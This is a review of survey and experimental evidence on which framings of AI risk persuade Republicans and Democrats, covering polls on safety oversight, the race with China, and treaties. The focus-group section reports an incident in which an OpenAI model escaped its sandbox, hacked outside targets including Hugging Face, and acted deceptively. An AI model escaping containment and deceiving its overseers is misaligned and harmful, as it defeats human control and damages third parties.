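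Ads were therefore often 50% more or less persuasive than average. Hewitt and colleagues tried to explain this variation with features that academics and consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, new facts and the type of messenger. Together these features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that predicted strong ads in 2018 did not do so in 2020. According to Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026*, the best ads in its 2025 tests could persuade on any topic. Swayable sells ad tests, so it benefits if campaigns believe that intuition is unreliable.

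The archive is a limited guide to messaging about AI risk because its ads came from one side of politics, and most promoted or attacked candidates rather than policies. It is still the best evidence that a plausible theory of persuasion can fail to predict which message will work best.

### How both sets of findings can hold

Feinberg and Willer mostly compare two arguments within one group, whereas Coppock compares the effects of one argument on two groups. These comparisons can give different impressions of the same facts. Suppose a national security message raises support for AI testing by 4 points in both parties and a message about jobs raises it by 1 point in both. The national security message is clearly the better choice for Republicans, yet persuasion is perfectly parallel. Tailoring pays only if the first message's lead over the second depends on party:

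matching effect = (effect of A − effect of B among Republicans) − (effect of A − effect of B among Democrats)

In this example it is (4 − 1) − (4 − 1), or zero. In the same-sex marriage experiment, with conservatives and liberals in place of the parties, it was 0.58 − (−0.44), or about 1 point on a five-point scale. The two bodies of work conflict over how large this number usually is, and the larger experiments suggest it is small.

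Tailoring could still help in ways these experiments don't measure, such as by holding people's attention. Survey participants have to look at the message, while people outside a survey can scroll past it. Hewitt and colleagues estimate in an appendix that ads in the 2020 races below the presidential level had about 100 times as much effect in surveys as in the field. If part of that gap comes from people ignoring the ads, a framing that keeps conservatives watching could plausibly matter more than one that is slightly more persuasive.

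Tailoring can also remove a specific objection. In *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist Diana Mutz points out that information may address an aspect of a policy that only some people care about. If Republicans are more likely than Democrats to oppose AI safeguards because they fear that China will pull ahead, a good answer to that fear should move more Republicans than Democrats. The answer would address a belief about the policy, so the effect wouldn't require the parties to have different moral values.

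The choice of messenger may matter most. Coppock's claim excludes group cues, meaning information about which side supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. Several of Coppock's critics note that most political messages outside surveys contain such cues. But Kim and colleagues cite two studies in which conservative messengers failed to make conservatives more supportive of environmental protection.

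### What each view predicts for AI risk

If matching a message to an audience's politics makes it more persuasive, framings that appeal to loyalty, authority or purity should work best with Republicans. National security and religious language are the obvious candidates. Framings about fairness, such as who loses out when companies automate jobs, should work best with Democrats. If persuasion is parallel, meaning that both parties respond to messages similarly, the same framings should work best with both.

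| Result to look for | If matching matters | If persuasion is parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking of framings | Differs between the parties | Similar in both parties |
| Difference in effect by party | Large, and in opposite directions for different framings | Usually a few points at most |
| Partisan gap in support for safeguards | Narrows when the framing suits the less supportive party | Stays about the same |
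| One generic message | Works poorly in at least one party | Works about as well as tailored messages |

Some results would fit either view. Messages about protecting children and preventing extinction both appeal to care, which most people in both parties seem to value highly, so equal success with Republicans and Democrats wouldn't be evidence against matching. Under either view, a message attributed to President Trump or to congressional Democrats could also move the parties in opposite directions.

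AI may also be a poor issue for moral reframing, which Feinberg and Willer developed to win over people who oppose a position. Most Republicans already say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Many of them don't need to be persuaded, so a message might do more by raising the issue's salience.

A study that uses only one message for each framing can't show that the framing itself made the difference. Based on the 2018 figures in the campaign archive, two ads picked at random would differ in their true effects by about 1.6 points on average. A national security message could therefore beat a jobs message by that much only because it was better written. To rule this out, researchers would have to test several messages of each kind.

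## Studies that compare several framings at once

Studies that compare several framings of AI risk mostly agree on which ones people say would move them to act. Jobs and children rank highest, and extinction ranks last or close to it. They agree less on whether warnings of catastrophe can work at all. None randomly assigned competing framings to enough Republicans and Democrats to show which framing persuades which party, so the evidence on party differences is indirect.

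### What people say would move them to act

The most detailed ranking comes from the MaxDiff survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. The Seismic Foundation produced it with the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the groups had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

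Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, and children also scored well. Weapons had modest appeal. The other three themes did worse, and existential risk scored lowest. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than stories and appeals to what other people think.

Chance is a minor problem for the overall ranking, because respondents saw each message about 3,500 times. A bigger weakness is that only three messages represent each theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, the average for the whole set. Existential risk could also have scored differently with another three messages. The result for children is the least open to this problem, because the three messages about them had the most similar scores.

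In the paper's detailed results, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst of six themes in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The theme of weapons of mass destruction showed the clearest political difference, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These groups overlap, so the result may reflect age as much as politics. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention than others to mental health.

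The framings that people call motivating may also differ from those that get them to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked framing could therefore lead people to worry and retrain, but lead few to call Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why the existential risk framing performed poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody had tested them directly on AI messages. A simpler possibility is that many respondents found extinction far-fetched. Advocates might overcome that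 disbelief with better evidence, but evidence would do little about a reluctance to think about death.

A framing that ranks below others can still have some effect. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports on a University of Zurich study that exposed more than 10,000 people to different narratives about AI. Narratives about future catastrophe raised concern, but present dangers resonated more strongly. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that respondents clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from tangible problems and took the tangible problems particularly seriously.

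### Two British studies

A large study by a British group apparently found a similar pattern. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in the March 27, 2026 issue of the newsletter The Batch. By Ng's account, the extinction message largely failed, messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better, and messages about job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. Ng strongly objects to this kind of research, which he sees as a search for whatever message will turn people against AI.

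Ng doesn't name the group or give the sample size, the wording or any results by party. The group is probably Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, but this is unconfirmed. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* reports that in recent research by Social Change Lab, AI-enabled warfare, meaning weapons that operate without meaningful human oversight, caused the greatest concern about AI.

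A separate British project, *The UK AI Compass* (2026), appeared on June 5, too late to be the study in Ng's letter. According to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, philanthropic donors funded the project, which included dial tests of five policy messages. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that a framing critical of billionaires appealed to both the populist right and the progressive left. Even most voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This suggests that hostility to the very rich can cross party lines in Britain, but the result depends on the content of the alternative, and Reform voters are an imperfect stand-in for Republicans.

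### Making catastrophe plausible to conservatives

Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that disbelief was a large part of the problem with the catastrophic risk framing. Engagious held dial tests on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its summary doesn't name a client or give dial scores or the number of participants, so readers have to rely on the company's interpretation.

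The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust of AI companies doesn't easily explain the difference, since Pew found in February 2026 that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt that the companies would act responsibly. Conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular, or may give less weight to expert warnings.

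Between the two rounds, the full extent of a real incident became public. An OpenAI model had left its sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing models, and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. It had also acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of these events. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped dismissing future catastrophes as implausible fearmongering.

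The incident is the most likely cause of the change, but the August script differed in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new claim scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. Participants may also have been reacting to the removal of the three executives.

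The company recommends presenting the argument in this order:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, then AI itself becoming a threat.
4. **Government action:** specific rules, which the script presents as necessary because the companies don't take safety seriously.

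The order is meant to earn the audience's trust with familiar harms, then use the incident to make less familiar ones believable. Engagious doesn't report trying a different order. Opening with the incident might work just as well, or better with an audience that soon stops listening.

The script proposed six measures: Energy Department tests of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for crises, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers. Participants in July supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story therefore seems to have changed what people feared more than which policies they supported. Advocates probably need the story if they want voters to take loss of control seriously, but may not if they only want incident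 reporting.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that officials would enforce them incompetently.

### Support for oversight under eight wordings

The best figures by party come from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stronger AI rules. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions made respondents choose between oversight and a lighter approach. The other three gave a short case for and against a single proposal, then asked whether respondents supported it. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The party figures below come from the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which also gives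 the full question wording.

| Oversight option in the question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards, against no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Focus on safety review, against a focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
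| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led standards, against company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The poll's most solid result is that majorities of both parties chose oversight every time. The 19-point range is not a treatment effect, because the questions differ in policy and format as well as framing, and the same people answered all of them. Mandatory standards may have come top partly because the alternative was no regulation of AI companies at all, which appealed to only 8%.

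The poll had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. After accounting for weighting, a partisan gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance. Most of the gaps in the table are therefore too small to interpret individually, including the 9-point Republican lead on national security testing.

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible. It says the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls for AI software and hardware, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. But its crosstabs contain wider gaps. Two rows in the table have gaps of 12 points, and when respondents chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The report also charts eight measures that at least 66% of Republicans supported, but the chart omits government-led standards, which 61% of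 Republicans supported, and shared international safety standards, which 49% supported.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose national security testing. But on another question, Democrats were 12 points more likely to choose the "safety review" option in the third row, which lists much the same dangers, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The partisan gap moved by 21 points between the two questions, too much to be chance. This weakens the case that security is the right framing for Republicans.

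One possible reason is that the testing question begins by saying the federal government has been working with AI companies. In June 2026 that meant the Trump administration, and 81% of the Republicans in the poll approved of Trump's performance, compared with 5% of the Democrats. The question about a review that White House officials were considering also produced a slight Republican lead. Republicans may have been responding to the administration's involvement as much as to the danger. Alternatively, the other option in the third row, helping American companies develop AI quickly, may have attracted Republicans who would otherwise have supported a review.

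The export controls question is better evidence that Republicans respond to foreign threats, because it mentions China and Russia but not the White House. But it concerns a different policy, so it can't show that a security framing would raise Republican support for testing. The parties barely differed on the broader goal, as 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans chose to keep powerful AI from America's enemies rather than give developers freedom to innovate.

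The alternative offered to respondents had a larger effect than any security wording. Respondents preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Answers to the poll's questions about data centers followed the same pattern. Quoting only the first result could give the impression that the public wants to halt AI development, when most respondents preferred mandatory standards if offered them.

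Three statements about human control drew the highest support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the serious risk of losing control, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The parties were within 5 points of each other on all three. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement without seeing an opposing argument. That format inflates support, so the results don't show that loss of control is a stronger framing than the eight in the table.

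### Experiments with a control group

Two research teams compared framings with a control group, so they could measure the framings' effects, but they studied narrower subjects. The FrameWorks Institute ran three experiments on bias in AI. The first, with 1,557 adults, tested definitions of AI and metaphors, such as AI "amplifying" society's biases. The second, with 2,931, compared twelve texts that appealed to fairness, rights or justice, assigned responsibility to government or society, described a better future, criticized corporate profit, or explained how biased data produce biased results. The third, with 3,379, tested descriptions of AI in everyday life. Participants then answered questions about AI and about policies such as independent audits of training data.

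The FrameWorks Institute also used interviews and focus groups, and its recommendations combine the different kinds of evidence. It reports that explaining AI in terms of data going in and results coming out helped dispel the idea that AI is unbiased. Describing the people involved at each stage made participants less likely to think AI can work without humans. FrameWorks advises advocates to give concrete examples of harm, especially to marginalized communities. It gives no effect sizes for these findings, so advocates can't judge how much the framings changed opinion.

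The recommendations are for the public as a whole, and the experiments were too small to support separate ones for Republicans and Democrats. The second experiment had twelve texts and a control group, with about 225 people per condition. That is enough to reliably detect an effect of about 13 percentage points on a yes/no question, but the effects on Republicans and Democrats would have to differ by nearly 30 points for the difference to be reliably detected. This limitation matters because all twelve texts mentioned harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and the parties might well respond differently to that.

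One of the FrameWorks Institute's recommendations works against other framings of AI risk, including those of campaigns that also want AI regulation. It advises advocates to define AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might one day take over. FrameWorks regards that as a success because it considers such fears a misconception that distracts people from bias. But the definition would remove the very concern that advocates worried about loss of control want to raise. It also reassures people on the wrong grounds, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to break out of a test environment.

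The second team, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans recruited online. Their paper, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, is a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics with Canadian public research funding. Some participants read that AI could sharply cut energy use and emissions from buildings. Others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of countries such as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read nothing.

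Participants rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 29 points and the positive one raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, changed much less. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points and the positive one lowered it by 4.2.

Even that small effect is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues got a p-value of 0.027 for the negative text using a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The test is legitimate because they registered the prediction in advance, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, just short of significance. Support for regulation was already fairly high in the control group, at 42 on the scale, but still had plenty of room to rise.

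The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, so an environmental framing can affect views of AI more generally. Whether the message cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. The researchers didn't ask about party, although the environment was one of the subjects on which Republicans and Democrats differed most in the Annenberg survey. A framing that moves the average American by 5 points could be moving mostly Democrats.

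### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, which is the main reason their results look inconsistent.

| Framing | Study | Overall result | Difference by party or ideology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Ranked first of six themes | Strong in all groups |
| Children | Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Ranked high, with the most consistent scores | Strong in all groups |
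| Weapons of mass destruction | Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Modest appeal | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest |
| Existential risk | Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Ranked last | Weak in most groups |
| AI-enabled warfare | British study in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, by March 2026 | Resonated better than extinction | Not given |
| National security testing | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 59% support | Republicans 65%, Democrats 56% |
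| Export controls | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% support | Republicans 72%, Democrats 61% |
| Human control ("off switch") | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 86% agree | Republicans 83%, Democrats 88% |
| Warnings from AI executives | Engagious, July 2026 | Mixed | Fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives |
| Hugging Face incident | Engagious, August 2026 | Made catastrophe plausible | Worked with both |
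| Bias | FrameWorks Institute, 2022–2023 | Reduced the belief that AI is unbiased | Samples too small to compare |
| Environmental cost | Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | Support for regulation up 5 points on a 200-point scale | Party not measured |

The results conflict most on catastrophic risk. It came last in October 2025, yet in June 2026 more than 80% of voters agreed with statements about keeping control of AI. Much of this difference comes from study design, because the October study used MaxDiff, which makes respondents choose between messages, whereas respondents to the June poll could agree with every statement. The messages also differed in content, since people can want an off switch as a sensible precaution without believing that AI might kill everyone.

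The timing of the studies probably explains less. In August 2026 advocates had an example they didn't have the previous October, the Hugging Face incident, and it may have made existential risk more credible. But voters strongly supported human control in June, before the full story came out. Repeating the 2025 ranking with a message about the incident would show whether extinction ranks low because it is unpleasant to think about or because people had seen no sign of it.

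The studies also compared different sets of framings. Trippenbach and colleagues' survey had no environmental theme, so it can't show whether data centers or emissions would have outranked jobs. Its closest theme to AI-enabled warfare was weapons of mass destruction, but a drone that chooses its own targets is a different worry from an AI-designed virus. The British study in Ng's letter seems to separate what concerns people from what makes them act. Warfare did well at raising concern, while jobs and children did well at prompting action.

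Results from three different methods suggest that national security framings appeal somewhat more to the right. Weapons messages appealed to Trump voters, Republicans were more supportive of export controls, and conservatives in the dial tests worried more than liberals about China obtaining American chips. This consistency is some evidence of a real difference, but none of the results shows that a security message changes Republicans' minds more than another message would.

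To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different framings of the same policy, with several texts for each framing. A test of six framings and a control group would need about 44,000 people to reliably detect a 5-point difference between parties in the relative effect of any two framings. That is more than 40 times as many people as either Trippenbach and colleagues or the AI Policy Institute surveyed.

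## National security and competition with China

People use the language of national security to make two opposite arguments about AI. The security argument is that the most capable models are dangerous, so companies should test them, protect them from theft and keep them out of adversaries' hands. The race argument is that China is close behind, so any rule that slows American companies could end the United States' lead. Both present AI as a source of power and China as a threat, so an advocate who makes the first argument can unintentionally strengthen the second.

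### Two arguments, two sets of policies

The security argument supports testing models for hacking and bioweapons abilities before release, protecting them better against theft, and banning the sale of advanced chips or models to hostile states. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, summarized the argument in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), saying that powerful AI "requires safeguards and it cannot fall into the wrong hands".

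The race argument leads to lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers, and preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. The White House has acted on that view. Politico's *Poll*, a May 2026 article on Republican divisions over AI, reports that the administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which would have required companies to be more transparent.

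Both the authoritarianism argument and the race argument can justify export controls on chips, so a person's support for controls doesn't reveal which argument they accept. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov survey 1,000 people from May 1 to 5, 2026. After hearing both sides, 67% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats chose to prohibit all sales. YouGov then asked people who opposed at least some exports for their best reason. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while 17% chose the need to build the biggest possible lead in a race. Supporters of exports also use the race argument, saying that American companies would dominate the Chinese market and give the United States a strategic advantage.

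Within a few years, the security argument in Washington became an argument for racing China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key members of the Biden administration grew concerned after ChatGPT's release about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks. The view spread in policy circles that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Policymakers who combined these ideas with the existing rivalry concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first.

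A message about a hostile state using AI to attack the power grid can lead voters to support testing because they fear that an untested American model will leak. But it could easily also make them fear that China will build a better model, and so favor faster development. Whether the message builds support for testing depends on which fear it raises more.

### What voters choose when caution could cost the lead

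Most polls that set caution against staying ahead of China find more support for caution, though the margins vary widely. The largest margin is in Fox News (2025), a poll of 1,001 registered voters conducted December 12 to 15, 2025. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 people in an older poll, from June 2024, which TIME reported. Another older poll, by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about the pace of AI development before and after raising the threat from China. It is undated but refers to a 2022 White House document.

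| Poll | Caution option | Speed option | Result | Split by party or vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| America's New Majority Project, undated, first asking | Policies that limit rapid AI development in the US | Policies that allow rapid development | 66% to 19% | Limits: Republicans 66%, Democrats 64% |
| Same poll, after raising China | Policies that put limits on development | Policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% | Not given |
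| TIME, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with "extremely powerful AI" | Large majority for caution | Caution: Republicans 75%, Democrats 75% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% to 19% | Majorities of both parties for caution |
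| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Less strict rules | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against |
| Politico, May 2026 | Making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | Not given for all adults | MAGA Trump voters 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
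| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Not slowing down | Split | Trump's voters especially likely to value the lead |

(Quotation marks show a poll's own words. The other entries paraphrase published descriptions of the questions. The April poll is by Change Research, and the September poll is by Politico.)

Fox News didn't publish a party split for its question, but the overall result limits how divided the parties can have been. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 41% of the sample. Even if everyone else chose careful development, just over half of Republicans must have chosen it too for the total to reach 80%. If nine in ten of the others chose it, about two-thirds of Republicans did. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) confirms that a majority of every group favored caution,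 though Republicans, men and people over 64 were more likely than others to prefer speed.

### How the wording moves the answer

The Fox News question didn't include losing the country's lead as a consequence of careful development, so someone could choose careful development and still believe America would stay ahead. Politico's May question did include that loss, and support for safety among Trump's voters was much weaker than the Fox News result implies for Republicans. The comparison is rough because Trump voters and Republicans are not the same group, and because Politico's respondents could decline to choose. In the MAGA group, 16% chose neither side, compared with 1% of Fox News respondents.

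Change Research's polls suggest the same thing. In March 2025, majorities of every party preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. In April 2026, the stated downside was potentially ceding the lead to China, and Swartz reports only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Naming a rival may have made the downside feel more real, or Republican opinion may have changed over the year.

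America's New Majority Project comes closer to isolating the effect of mentioning China, because it gave the same people much the same choice twice, the second time asking them to consider the threat from China. Support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14, though half of all respondents still wanted limits. The poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have switched because they guessed what the pollster wanted. The project also doesn't report how far each party moved. Among the coalition it studies, which it calls "New Majority" voters, support for rapid development rose by 15 points, almost the same as the overall rise.

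Which option mentions the adversary also matters. In the 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, the careful option would stop terrorists and foreign adversaries from getting tools they could use against the United States. A Republican worried about China could therefore choose caution, and support was identical in the two parties. In the Fox News question, China appeared only in the option for speed. The 2024 result is good evidence that Republicans accept the security argument, but it overstates their willingness to give up a lead, because giving up a lead was not part of the question.

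Questions about regulating AI also differ from questions about slowing it down. In May, only 13% of Trump voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, took the results to mean that voters want moderate outcomes and "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". Even belief in an extreme danger doesn't guarantee support for a slowdown. In September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing it down. People may doubt that an American slowdown would reduce the danger if China carried on.

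### How much people value the lead

The partisan gap is larger in polls about American leadership that don't mention a tradeoff. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. The age gap was even larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving that answer, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports that older people tended to rate American dominance as more important.

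Beliefs about which country is ahead don't readily explain why Democrats were less likely than Republicans to consider US leadership in AI important. In the Pew survey, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced, while 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought the United States was.

Some people also reject the idea of an AI race when a survey gives them that option. American Compass asked how important it was to win the AI race and included the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. Among Democrats, 35% chose that answer and 21% called winning very important, compared with 19% and 49% of Republicans. (The think tank's summary says that 54% of all respondents considered winning at least somewhat important, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.) A poll without this option would push many Democrats to rate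 the importance of a race they don't believe exists.

People can want America to stay ahead of China in AI and also want rules for the technology. Change Research's March 2025 poll found majority support for maintaining America's lead, slowing China's progress, and making rules stricter. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey in which guardrails were more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology. The survey was conducted for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants limits on AI and so had an interest in that result. Ranking two popular goals also doesn't show what people would do if they had to give one up.

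### Experiments on race rhetoric

Randomized evidence is scarce, and the most relevant experiment is old. It appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report. Researchers first told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official calling for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

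Respondents then gave their views on two policies: investing more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, and cooperating with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer. Only the Musk article did, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

The experiment doesn't show that race rhetoric is harmless, because everyone, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. It measured only what the nationalist article added to that claim. It is also unclear why the Musk article succeeded when the Hawking article, which described the same danger, failed. The messenger, the wording or chance could explain the difference. GovAI doesn't break down the effects by party, and the experiment predates ChatGPT.

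GovAI also found that most people didn't see military investment and cooperation as opposites. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). Readers of the Musk article were more likely to see a conflict. GovAI concluded that advocates who want to warn about an arms race have to explain the trade-off, because the public doesn't assume there is one.

Trump himself now makes the race argument, so it also carries a party cue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in September 2026. An experiment that attributed the argument to an unnamed official would not include this cue.

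### Whether a verifiable agreement answers the China objection

Advocates of a slowdown often answer the race argument by proposing an agreement that binds both countries. The obvious objection is that China would cheat. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. That question was about trust, whereas serious proposals rely on inspection. Some conservative men in the Engagious dial tests also raised China as an objection without prompting.

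*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains when inspection would be enough. It treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to a race but fears being the only one to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to the United States, racing alone is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that China complies, then:

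expected value of restraint = 4p

expected value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. Inspections can raise p to that level even if neither side trusts the other.

The result changes if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If it is worth 5, racing has an expected value of 2 + 3p, which is higher than 4p at every level of confidence. Confidence that China will comply then makes cheating more attractive, because it means America would win. Inspections could still help by exposing a cheater quickly, so that the other side could resume work before it fell far behind. But each side would be tempted to advance in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for a verified pause between the United States and China.

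The framing affects which of these situations people think they are in. If a message presents advanced AI as a weapon that gives its owner lasting dominance, being the only one to race looks like the best outcome, and an agreement looks naive. If people think nobody could control such a system, they see much less to win. Emphasizing loss of control therefore makes a better case for a treaty than presenting AI as a decisive weapon, even if the weapon framing is what first gets a conservative audience to listen.

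Inspections can also reveal military secrets, and *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. The harder it is to tell a permitted use of a technology from a forbidden one, the more inspectors have to see. The paper therefore argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that states might accept the intrusion for superintelligence alone because the benefit would be so large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its governing council and each use their own information to verify compliance.

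The closest evidence on public opinion comes from a University of Maryland survey that asked Americans to weigh arguments about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. One argument against the treaty was that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, while 74% to 81% found the supporting ones convincing. After weighing both, 74% favored a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, and the parties did not differ significantly. This suggests that people can take the objection seriously and still support an agreement. But banning one type of weapon would require giving up less than limiting a technology that could also bring growth and medical advances.

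People who are hostile toward China can still support deals with it. American Compass classified 39% of respondents as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and unrestricted chip exports. Even in this group, 55% wanted Trump to seek greater economic cooperation at a summit in Beijing, and only 24% wanted a hard line. China might also accept limits on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found in a seven-country survey that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, although public opinion has less influence on policy in China than in a democracy.

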